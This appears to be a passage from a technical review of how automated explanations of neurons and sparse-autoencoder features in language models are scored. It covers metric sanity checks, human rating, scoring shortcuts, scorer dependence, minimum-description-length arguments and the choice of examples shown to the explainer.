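Some of these failures come from the formula and would occur even with a perfect scorer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the example of a neuron that activates on pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating images that fit the description, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of fitting images that activate the neuron, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of the measures in the example, only intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for "pet" and lower for every other description.

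Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 metrics. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron's concept, which list the inputs that contain it. The missing labels test deletes a random half of these labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A metric passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The tests used both real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. In a separate comparison, the researchers used neurons whose function they knew to measure how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as the perfect value.

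| Metric | Score falls with labels missing | Score falls with extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

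The percentages are for the real neurons. Besides IoU and correlation over all inputs, the metrics that passed were the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed both tests.

Most of the failures occur because features are rare. Suppose that a feature is active on 100 texts out of 10,000, and that a description fits those 100 and another 100. Half of the texts it fits don't activate the feature. But the description correctly classifies all 100 activating texts and 9,800 of the 9,900 others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.995. The correlation between its predictions and the feature's actual activity is 0.70. Balanced accuracy penalizes these false positives less as features become rarer, and SAE training is designed to make features rare.

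Detection and fuzzing, two of the most common tests, report balanced accuracy or AUC, both of which favour broad descriptions. Simulation, another common test, uses correlation, which passes except when it is calculated on a mixture of top and random texts, as it usually is. With so many strongly activating texts in the sample, the correlation behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why even the most confident GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates when Huang and colleagues tested whether each neuron activated on all the texts that fit its description and on no others.

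Tests in which a model writes new texts err in the opposite direction. Given the description "'stop' after 'don't'", the model would write texts that all activate the feature, and the score would not show that the feature also activates on "stop" after "won't". FADE's clarity score has this bias. Its purity score guards against it, which is a good reason to report the two together.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing their checks necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. The checks use correct labels throughout, so they don't test what happens when a scorer misreads the description or gets the answer from somewhere else.

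### Asking people

Human ratings usually have the same flaw. Raters see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. This again measures recall, so raters would accept "animal" for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this in their crowdsourcing study by using the raters' answers to estimate the correlation over the whole image set.

With three raters for every image, this would have cost about $600 for a single description. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless, because it may contain no image with a lizard in it at all. So they chose images unevenly. They wrote the correlation as an average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept, both shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The images that matter most for this average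 are those where the product is large. The image-text model SigLIP gave a rough guess of $c_i$ in advance, and images with a large guessed product were more likely to go to the raters. The estimate then corrects for the uneven choice:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i \bar c_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of chosen images, $p_i$ the probability of choosing image $i$ in a uniform sample and $q_i$ the probability actually used. An image that was ten times as likely to appear as in a uniform sample counts a tenth as much. This needed about 30 times fewer labels for the same accuracy.

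Raters also make mistakes, which is a serious problem when the concept is rare. At an error rate of 13%, most "yes" answers for a concept present in one image out of a hundred are false. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the answers with Bayes' rule. With a prior probability of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability that the concept is present to only about 31%, whereas a majority vote would treat it as certain. They also tried taking the prior from SigLIP, which cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of five. The cost per description fell to 72 cents.

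The weighted-sum method scored highest in the study's comparison of five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. All the scores were low, with the weighted-sum method averaging 0.19 and the other four between 0.12 and 0.16. Each sum was reduced to a single concept for this comparison, so the weights cannot explain the result. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute it to this method being the only one that chose its concept to fit the whole range of activations. The methods that used language models produced more detailed descriptions, which varied more in quality and were often too specific for the weaker activations.

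The methods ranked much the same as in an automatic test in which SigLIP alone judged the images, and Oikarinen and colleagues take this as support for the automatic test. Some of the agreement is to be expected, since SigLIP also chose the images and, in one version, supplied the prior. Without that prior, one of the language-model methods ranked second among the human raters on ResNet-50 but fourth in the automatic test, though the winner was the same in both. A revised version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), uses three raters and 180 images per neuron, at a cost of about $2.20 per description, and still reports an expected error of 20 to 25% in its correlations. That error is small enough for comparing methods over many neurons but rather large for judging a single neuron.

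Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions of language-model features fit particular texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Surprisal and embedding scores had much lower correlations, at 0.34 and 0.32. The raters judged how well a description matched a text, so they could also have given high ratings to descriptions that were too broad.

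### High scores without the description

All these tests rely on the scorer getting its answers from the description. Chen checked whether simple rules could predict the answers from the test items without using the description or the words of the text.

The main material was 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small. A typical run has twenty activating texts and five non-activating ones. In each activating text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that text. A non-activating text has no such tokens, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation per activating text, rounded up. More tokens are above zero than above the threshold, so the non-activating texts get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

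The invented weekday neuron, treated as a feature, shows the effect. In "The shop shuts on Monday, not Friday" its activations were 2 on "on", 9 on "Monday" and 1 on "Friday". Three tokens were active, but only "Monday" reaches the threshold of 2.7, so the item becomes "The shop shuts on «Monday», not Friday", with one mark. If the other activating texts also have three active tokens, $n$ is 3, and a non-activating item might be "«The» cat «slept» by the «door»". Anyone who knows $n$ can answer "no" to every item with three marks and "yes" to the rest, without learning that the feature has to do with weekdays. In the run for a real feature, number 24047, every activating text had one mark and every non-activating text had two, so answering by the number of marks got all 25 items right.

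Over all the runs, the counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had scored the same items given the description averaged 0.838. The rule has the advantage of using $n$. A version without $n$ answers "yes" whenever an item has fewer marks than the most heavily marked item in its run, and it reached 0.905. Chen then fixed this version in advance and tested it on 500 further features, where it scored 0.902 and the models scored 0.844. For Gemma-2-2B there were only 27 stored runs. The rule with $n$ also scored higher than the models there, 0.981 to 0.794, but the result without $n$ was too uncertain to show which did better.

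A scorer can also do well by using position alone. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. A simulator that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gets a correlation of 0.732 whatever the description. Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring software, no longer centres its texts by default, but it always marks the same position in negative items. A rule based only on that mark scores 0.978.

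#### Within texts and between texts

In simulation there is a further source of easy credit. Take two texts of two tokens each, with activations 0 and 8 in one and 0 and 0 in the other. A simulator that predicts 4 and 4 for the first and 0 and 0 for the second has no idea which token matters, yet its correlation is 0.58. Chen separates the two kinds of success with a standard identity:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B \hat B}\; r_{\text{between}} .$$

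Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average from its tokens' values, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The quantity $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicts only the neuron's average activation in each text can score at most $\sqrt{B}$, which in the example is the full 0.58.

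For the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons that Chen sampled, this ceiling averaged 0.288, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. A predictor that knew only each text's average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, would therefore have outscored GPT-4. Such a predictor needs the true activations, so it is useful only for comparison. A description that names the right topic should get credit for predicting differences between texts, but the overall correlation alone cannot show that it identifies the right tokens.

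#### The shuffled description

Chen built cleaner texts for 49 features to test whether a scorer can use a description. The texts were 64 tokens long and began at random points, so the strongest activation could be anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. Most of the 0.331 came from within texts (0.285), where knowing the topic doesn't help. A small open Llama model also did better with the right descriptions (0.194, against 0.019 with shuffled ones).

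This is the best evidence so far that simulation can measure something about a description. It also provides a standard that Chen wants others to adopt. Under this standard, a score counts as evidence about a description only if it beats the score of every rule that ignores the description, and the score from a shuffled description does not.

The scorers did not necessarily use this shortcut. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that each non-activating text received the marks of an activating text of the same length. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, went from 0.861 to 0.860 in a fresh run, so it had apparently not been counting marks. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer. In the original runs, it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when they had no mark in the centre,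 though such texts may be harder to judge.

The shortcuts therefore mainly distort the level of the scores. By itself, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is little evidence of a good description, since counting gets 0.97. Chen did not find that the shortcuts also distort rankings. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored and the cleaner texts, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the one pair of SAEs that Chen could rescore, equalising the marks changed the gap between them by only 0.004. Published rankings may well be sound, but this evidence is weak because it comes from very few scorers and SAEs. Chen also planted an artificial cue to check whether the ranking test could detect distortion, but the cue hardly changed the ranking, so nobody knows how much distortion the test would catch.

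### The scorer as a second interpreter

Even with clean items and a good formula, a score depends on how the explainer turns activations into words and how the scorer turns those words back into predictions. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues described explanations that scored at least 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour "according to GPT-4", and every automatic score needs the same kind of qualification.

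An evaluating model's interpretation of a description can change with the task. The feature for the idiom "under one's belt" was described as "belt". When the model had to write texts for this description, it used the word literally, and the feature stayed inactive. When the same model had to judge texts that contained the idiom, it accepted them as matching the description.

Changing the scoring model has a similar effect. On the same stored fuzzing items for 50 features, Chen found average scores of 0.790 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.841 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.858 for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Paulo and colleagues got lower scores from smaller scorers, and higher simulation scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama. The form of the question also affects the score. Given the same GPT-4 descriptions of the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.125 when it predicted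 all the activations of a text in one pass, and 0.068 when it answered a separate question about each token.

Models disagree most about partial matches. In a comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's ratings agreed with GPT-4o's on 93% of the texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept, but on only 45% of those in which it found the concept partly present. Vague descriptions produce many partial matches, so their scores depend more on which model rates them. Models may also share biases that comparing them won't reveal. For example, Puri and colleagues suspect that a model describing a feature for a concept in one language would mention the language only if it isn't English.

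The scores can still be used to compare descriptions. EleutherAI found that scorers of different sizes give different scores but tend to agree on which descriptions are better, so a comparison is fairly safe as long as the scorer stays the same. Comparing scores from papers that used different scorers is riskier, and so is treating a score as a fixed property of the description. A fuzzing score of 0.84 from Gemini means that Gemini, using the description, answered correctly 84% of the time on those items, averaged over the two kinds of item, but a person may understand the same description differently.

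## How long a description must be

None of these scores accounts for the length of a description. An explainer could copy out every text on which a neuron fires, and a scorer could then identify those texts perfectly, but nobody would have learned what the neuron does. Researchers usually prevent this by asking for a short description, as Bills and colleagues did, but they can't use a word limit in the prompt to judge whether an extra clause improves a description enough to justify the added length. The minimum description length principle offers a way to judge this.

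### Counting the bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same text, but only the sender has a record of a neuron's activations on it. The sender wants to transmit this record in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. If the two agree in advance on how likely each value is, the sender can use short codes for likely values and long codes for unlikely ones. The best code for a value with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

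A description changes these probabilities. A receiver who has read "days of the week" will expect activity on "Monday" and none on "shop", so the record takes fewer bits to send. But the sender has to transmit the description as well, so the total cost is

$$L(d) \;-\; \log_2 P_R(a \mid d, \text{text}).$$

Here $L(d)$ is the number of bits needed for the description $d$, $a$ is the record of activations, and $R$ is the reader, the person or model that turns the description into probabilities. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the reader's predictions. The best description is the one with the lowest total, so a longer description is better only if it reduces the second term by more bits than it adds to the first. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this two-part sum the most common form of the principle, though it uses a statistical model in place of the English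 phrase. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, for a neural network, the second term is the same quantity as the usual training loss.

### A phrase, a list of exceptions and a table

This example uses the invented weekday neuron again, but records only whether it fires on each token, not how strongly. The neuron fires on 100 of the text's 100,000 tokens. A receiver without a description knows only that it fires on one token in a thousand. Encoding the record for this receiver takes 1,141 bits, about 10 for each firing and 144 for all the inactive tokens together.

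The sender could begin with the phrase "days of the week after the word 'on'". Suppose the phrase takes 75 bits and fits 100 tokens, and the neuron fires on 90 of those and on 10 other tokens. If the receiver knows these rates, the corrections take 47 bits for the tokens that fit and 147 bits for the rest.

The sender could also add a clause for each of the 20 errors, such as "but not in song titles". At 40 bits a clause, this adds 800 bits and leaves no errors to correct. Or the sender could replace the English description with a table of the 100 positions where the neuron fires. That takes about as many bits as using no description, because the table is the record in another form.

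| Code | Description | Corrections | Total for 100,000 tokens | Total for 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | 75 | 194 | 269 | 2,017 |
| Phrase with 20 exceptions | 875 | 0 | 875 | 875 |
| Table of positions | 1,141 | 0 | 1,141 | 11,408 |

The last column assumes that the same patterns continue at the same rate in the longer text, so each exception applies ten times instead of once. In the shorter text, a clause takes 40 bits and saves about 10 on average, so the sender should leave it out. In the longer text, it saves about 97. The list starts to need fewer bits in total than the plain phrase at around 410,000 tokens. The best length for a neuron's description therefore grows with the amount of behaviour it has to cover, so no single length is correct. The table grows with the text and gives no information about any other text.

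The total number of bits also penalises broad descriptions, which balanced accuracy often fails to do. In the earlier example, a feature is active on 100 texts out of 10,000, and its description fits those and another 100. Recording which texts activate the feature takes 808 bits without a description. With the broad description it takes 200, one for each text that fits, because only half of those texts activate the feature. A description that fitted only the right 100 texts would need no corrections, so it could be up to 200 bits longer than the broad one without increasing the total.

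### How soon a phrase pays for itself

Most simulation scores are correlations, and under one simplifying assumption a correlation converts directly into bits. Suppose that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$. Predictions that correlate with them at $r$, once rescaled, leave errors with variance $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$. Sending a Gaussian value to a fixed precision costs a constant plus half the base-2 logarithm of its variance. The constant cancels, and the saving per token is

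$$\tfrac12\log_2\sigma^2-\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(\sigma^2(1-r^2)\big) = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the saving is about 0.21 bits per token, so a 75-bit description saves its own length after about 360 tokens. At $r = 0.16$, the average that Chen found for GPT-4's simulations of GPT-2 XL neurons, the saving is 0.019 bits per token, so this takes about 4,000 tokens. That is only a few pages of text, so a rather poor description can pass this test. Comparing the total number of bits needed with each of two descriptions is more informative than checking whether one of them saves its own length.

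Some of the saving may not come from the description. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored texts without descriptions, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. If a reader scores 0.5 with a description and 83% of that without one, the description saves only 0.07 bits per token, and it takes about 1,050 tokens to save as many bits as are needed to write the description.

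These figures are only illustrative, because sparse activations are not Gaussian. The short phrase's predictions correlate at 0.90 with the weekday neuron's yes-or-no record. The phrase saves 947 of the 1,141 bits needed to encode that record without a description, but the formula gives a saving of about 120,000 bits across the text. The actual saving matches the length of the phrase after about 7,900 tokens, whereas the formula gives 63. A better calculation for real activations would give zero its own probability and use a separate distribution for the non-zero values.

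### How length depends on the reader

The 75 bits for the phrase were an assumption. A language model can supply an actual figure, because it assigns a probability to every token given the ones before it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures a text by adding up the code lengths of its tokens. If a description has $n$ tokens and the model gives the $i$-th one probability $q_i$, its length is

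$$L(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}.$$

After "days of the", the word "week" is so likely that it takes almost no bits to encode. The encoded length depends on the model and on how it divides text into tokens, so sender and receiver have to agree on both.

The length of the corrections depends even more on the reader. A neuron might fire on the names of Ottoman grand viziers, for example. "Ottoman grand viziers" is a complete description for a reader who can recognise the names, but for one who can't, the sender has to add them. A hundred names at 20 bits each would add 2,000 bits, making the shortest description many times longer.

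A reader can also know the concept but misjudge how reliably the neuron responds to it. Coding with the wrong probabilities requires extra bits, and *Theory as data compression* (2026) shows that the expected excess equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, a reader might expect the weekday neuron to fire on half of the tokens that fit the phrase when it actually fires on 90% of them. Each of those tokens then takes 1 bit to code, instead of 0.47 on average.

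A description can be very short if the reader already has the information it would convey. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that an object's complexity is trivially small in a programming language that has a built-in command for it. Similarly, if a language model were trained to understand a new word as standing for one neuron's behaviour, the description would be one token long. A reader with a copy of the target model would need no description, since it could run the text through that model and read off the neuron's activations.

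#### Why the invariance theorem does not help

Mathematicians have a well-known answer to this kind of dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity $C_U(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer $U$ print it. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $b_{UV}$ such that

$$|C_U(x) - C_V(x)| \le b_{UV} \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

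The proof works because each computer can simulate the other. Any program for $V$ will run on $U$ if an interpreter is placed before it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the programming languages LISP and Python as an example. The constant for this pair may be large, but it is negligible for long enough strings.

Neuron descriptions are far too short for the difference in length allowed by the invariance theorem to be negligible. That difference can be as large as the interpreter one computer needs to run the other's programs. If only one computer has a language model built in, the interpreter may have to include the model. A model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits. At 75 bits each, descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take 23 million bits, less than a five-thousandth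 of that. The theorem therefore allows two readers to disagree completely about which of two phrases is shorter.

The constant is only an upper limit, and two language models trained on similar text may agree quite closely in practice. Researchers would have to measure this, which they could do by choosing the readers before seeing any descriptions, using the same readers for every comparison, and checking whether the ranking of the descriptions changes between readers.

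Such measurements could also help remove explainer artefacts. A remark that people arrange meetings on weekdays adds bits to the description without improving the predictions, so the principle would remove it. But a model with the same habits as the explainer will assign the remark a high probability and therefore encode it in few bits. The difference in total bits could then be too small to detect, which is a good reason to include readers unlike the explainer.

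#### What researchers have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured English descriptions of neurons in bits. The nearest work, *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026), measures prompts. It uses a fixed language model in place of the universal computer and counts the random bits needed to make the model produce a given output. For a model that answers without a separate thinking stage, this number is less than 2 bits above $-\log_2$ of the output's probability. A prompt is worth $b$ bits if it makes the output $2^b$ times as likely. If the prompt were a description and the output were a neuron's activations, this value would be the number of bits the description saves in corrections. Pass does not subtract the bits needed to write the prompt itself, so a researcher would have to do that separately.

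Research on descriptions has measured their length in words instead. Zhang and Wang asked for descriptions of 2,240 SAE features in at most 15, 30 or 60 words. The explainer's descriptions averaged about 23, 29 and 35 words, which is over the lowest limit and well below the highest. Accuracy on a strict ranking test rose slightly with length, from 57.3% to 58.9% and then 60.2%. We can't tell from these percentages whether the extra words saved more bits than they used.

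When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased descriptions of SAE features, the features' simulation scores changed little. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the results were 0.86 and 0.93 for the two target models. If this also holds for shorter paraphrases, an explainer could shorten its descriptions with little effect on how well they predict the features' activations.

### Bits for features

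The most detailed use of description length in this field measures the codes of SAE features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send a layer's whole activation vector. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The receiver rebuilds the vector with the decoder, the part of the SAE that stores the features' directions. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

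$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

because naming one feature out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. A published SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, about 65 of them active at once, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per activation. Sending all 768 numbers of the original vector at the same precision takes 5,376.

At the opposite extreme, an SAE could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied by $B$ where their formula adds it, and the formula gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, though by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours it, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

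Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same calculation to choose the size of an SAE. They set a maximum reconstruction error and train SAEs of different sizes that stay within it. They then round the activations as coarsely as the limit allows, add up the bits needed for each feature, and keep the SAE with the smallest total. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, SAEs with few features learned small fragments of digits, and very large ones learned something close to whole digits from the data. The SAE with the smallest total was between these sizes and learned pen strokes that several digits share.

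Minimizing the number of active features, the usual measure of sparsity, does not always give the shortest description. Suppose that two features are each active 10% of the time, independently of each other. An SAE that represents them directly has an average of 0.20 active features and a description length of 0.94 bits. It could instead use three features, for the first alone, the second alone and both together. This lowers the average to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. Splitting the features this way does shorten the description if they nearly always occur together. For instance, if both are active 9% of the time and each is active alone 1% of the time, the description length falls from 0.94 to 0.60 bits.

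These figures don't include any English. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features themselves as the explanation, and turning them into English as a further step. English labels couldn't simply replace the decoder, because "days of the week" doesn't specify a direction in 768 dimensions. Some newer models, however, are designed to rebuild activations from text. The choice of SAE still affects the English. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a forum post, argues that the usual process of turning activations into features and then features into English doesn't give a unique explanation of the same activations. It proposes using description length to choose one.

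### Whether the shortest description is the true one

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask why anyone should prefer a short description, apart from convenience. They count simplicity among the most important "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits given some background theory, and its Kolmogorov complexity. The background theory plays the same role as the reader in the two-part code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure suits interpretability.

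Another of their virtues is being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ has it if no small edit would increase

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part cost with its sign reversed. The weekday phrase with 20 exceptions fails the test on the 100,000-token text, because deleting any one of the clauses lowers the total cost.

A description that saves many bits is also unlikely to fit by luck. If the weekday neuron fired at random on one token in a thousand, a code fixed in advance would have a chance of at most $2^{-k}$ of saving $k$ bits or more. The short phrase saves 872 bits even after we subtract the 75 bits needed to write it, so the chance of a saving this large would be at most $2^{-872}$. Subtracting the 75 bits corrects for the explainer having had many phrases to choose from. Without that correction, an explainer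 that tried enough phrases would eventually find one that fitted by accident.

This argument shows that the phrase captures a real pattern in the activations, but a network can produce the same pattern in different ways. The weekday neuron might combine a signal for "weekday" with a signal for "after 'on'". Or the network might have memorised seven separate pairs, from "on Monday" to "on Sunday". Either way, the activations would be identical on every text and the phrase would be the shortest description. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could disable whatever makes the neuron respond to "on Monday" and check whether it still responds to "on Tuesday". Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model,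 and explanatory faithfulness only if it follows the same steps.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* when they divided the weights of a small language model into simple components. They wanted each input to need as few components as possible. Components that each memorise one input and its output would meet that requirement, but they would form a lookup table of the training data and show nothing about how the model works. To exclude such solutions, the researchers also required that removing the unneeded components in any combination preserve the model's output, even when the combination was chosen to do the most damage.

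Bushnaq and colleagues regard short codes for activations and short codes for weights as proxies for what researchers want, a short account of the computation, and they know of no general way to measure its simplicity. They also accept that the shortest useful account will not be completely faithful, because it will omit parts of the network that seem inactive but can still affect the output slightly. They think the omission is usually worthwhile, because the account becomes much shorter and still predicts almost every case of interest.

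## Which parts of a neuron's behaviour a description covers

Most descriptions of neurons leave things out because the explainer was never shown them. It is given a few texts, usually those with the highest activations, and in the standard procedure it gets no information about how the neuron affects the model's output. Leaving out rare behaviour would be reasonable if someone had examined it and decided that it hardly matters.

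### The examples the explainer sees

Two years before OpenAI's project, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the examples that activate a neuron most can badly mislead people who describe it. They ran four collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The collections included Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books from BookCorpus. For each collection, annotators read the sentences that activated a neuron most and noted what those sentences had in common. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for one thing on Quora, another on Wikipedia and another in the books. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

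Random directions in BERT's activation space, which have no special role in the network, looked just as meaningful as the neurons. The geometry of that space explains much of this. Suppose that every sentence is a point on a map, and that a neuron's activation measures how far north the point lies. BERT puts sentences with similar meanings close together, so the northernmost Quora questions are probably neighbours and share a topic. The northernmost Wikipedia sentences are in a different area and share a different topic, and neither topic describes what the neuron measures. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute the result to annotators' mistakes and to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences.

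A description based on one collection of text can be accurate there and wrong elsewhere, and a score computed on the same collection won't reveal the problem. The choice of text also affects which features get a description. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, an average of 15% of the features in each layer of a large SAE never fired. With text closer to the training data, only 1% never fired. Van der Ben and colleagues encountered the same selection effect. They measured how much descriptions and scores vary with the text source and the random draw of examples.

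Even within a single collection of texts, a description based on the top examples can be too narrow or too broad. It can be too narrow because these texts often have more in common than the feature requires. It can be too broad because an explainer that sees only texts on which the feature fires cannot tell where the firing stops, which is why "days of the week" seemed to fit the invented weekday neuron. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* attributes both faults to pipelines that ignore weaker activations and texts on which the feature is inactive.

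Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 40 examples for the explainer: the top activations, a random sample of all activating texts, and equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. They tested every description on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with top examples, 0.76 with random ones and 0.77 with equal numbers from each tenth. Detection scores rose from 0.72 to 0.74 with either of the broader samples. These gains are small compared with the differences between features, and embedding scores fell with the broader samples.

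The averages don't show that descriptions based on top examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the texts that activate the feature weakly. A test that used only strongly activating texts would not have shown these misses. Two SAE features from Gemma 2 9B show that using top examples can make a description much better or much worse.

| Feature | Examples shown | Gist of the description | Fuzzing | Detection |
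|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Top | Things that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Separation in space or time, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Leftover food | Top | Food, often leftovers, and eating or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Leftover food | Whole range | Words next to prepositions, articles and words of possession | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The top examples alone gave the explainer no evidence that the first feature also fires on the television series *Buffy*. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range, its description of the second feature missed the food. So no single sampling rule suits every feature. Since scoring takes fairly little compute, a researcher could have the explainer write one description from each sample and keep the one that scores better over the whole range.

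One reason to describe weaker activations is that together they can account for most of a neuron's effect on the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image network, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 15 images with the highest activations, which is the number MILAN uses, accounted for only 0.26% of a neuron's total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. An image in the top 15 had nearly nine times the effect of an average one, but there were tens of thousands of other images. The total adds up the sizes of all changes, including a great many tiny ones. SAE features should show a different pattern, because they are zero on most inputs and so have no effect there.

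SAE features can fail to fire on texts that look just like their top examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for each feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Among 1,347 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, because people in a blind comparison rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

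That is only about 6% of the well-scored features, though the researchers had already excluded most of this SAE's features because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. For the affected features, a description such as "harmful requests" would be true of every example but would mislead a reader who expected the feature to fire on all harmful requests. In early trials, adding descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general and imprecise, so Tian and colleagues left them out.

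### Firing on everything described and nothing else

GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had the same problems. Huang and colleagues took each description to mean that the neuron activates on every string that fits the description and on no others. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote a sentence around each one. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description. Over 95% of the sentences passed a manual check, and the researchers removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

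On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information. Descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

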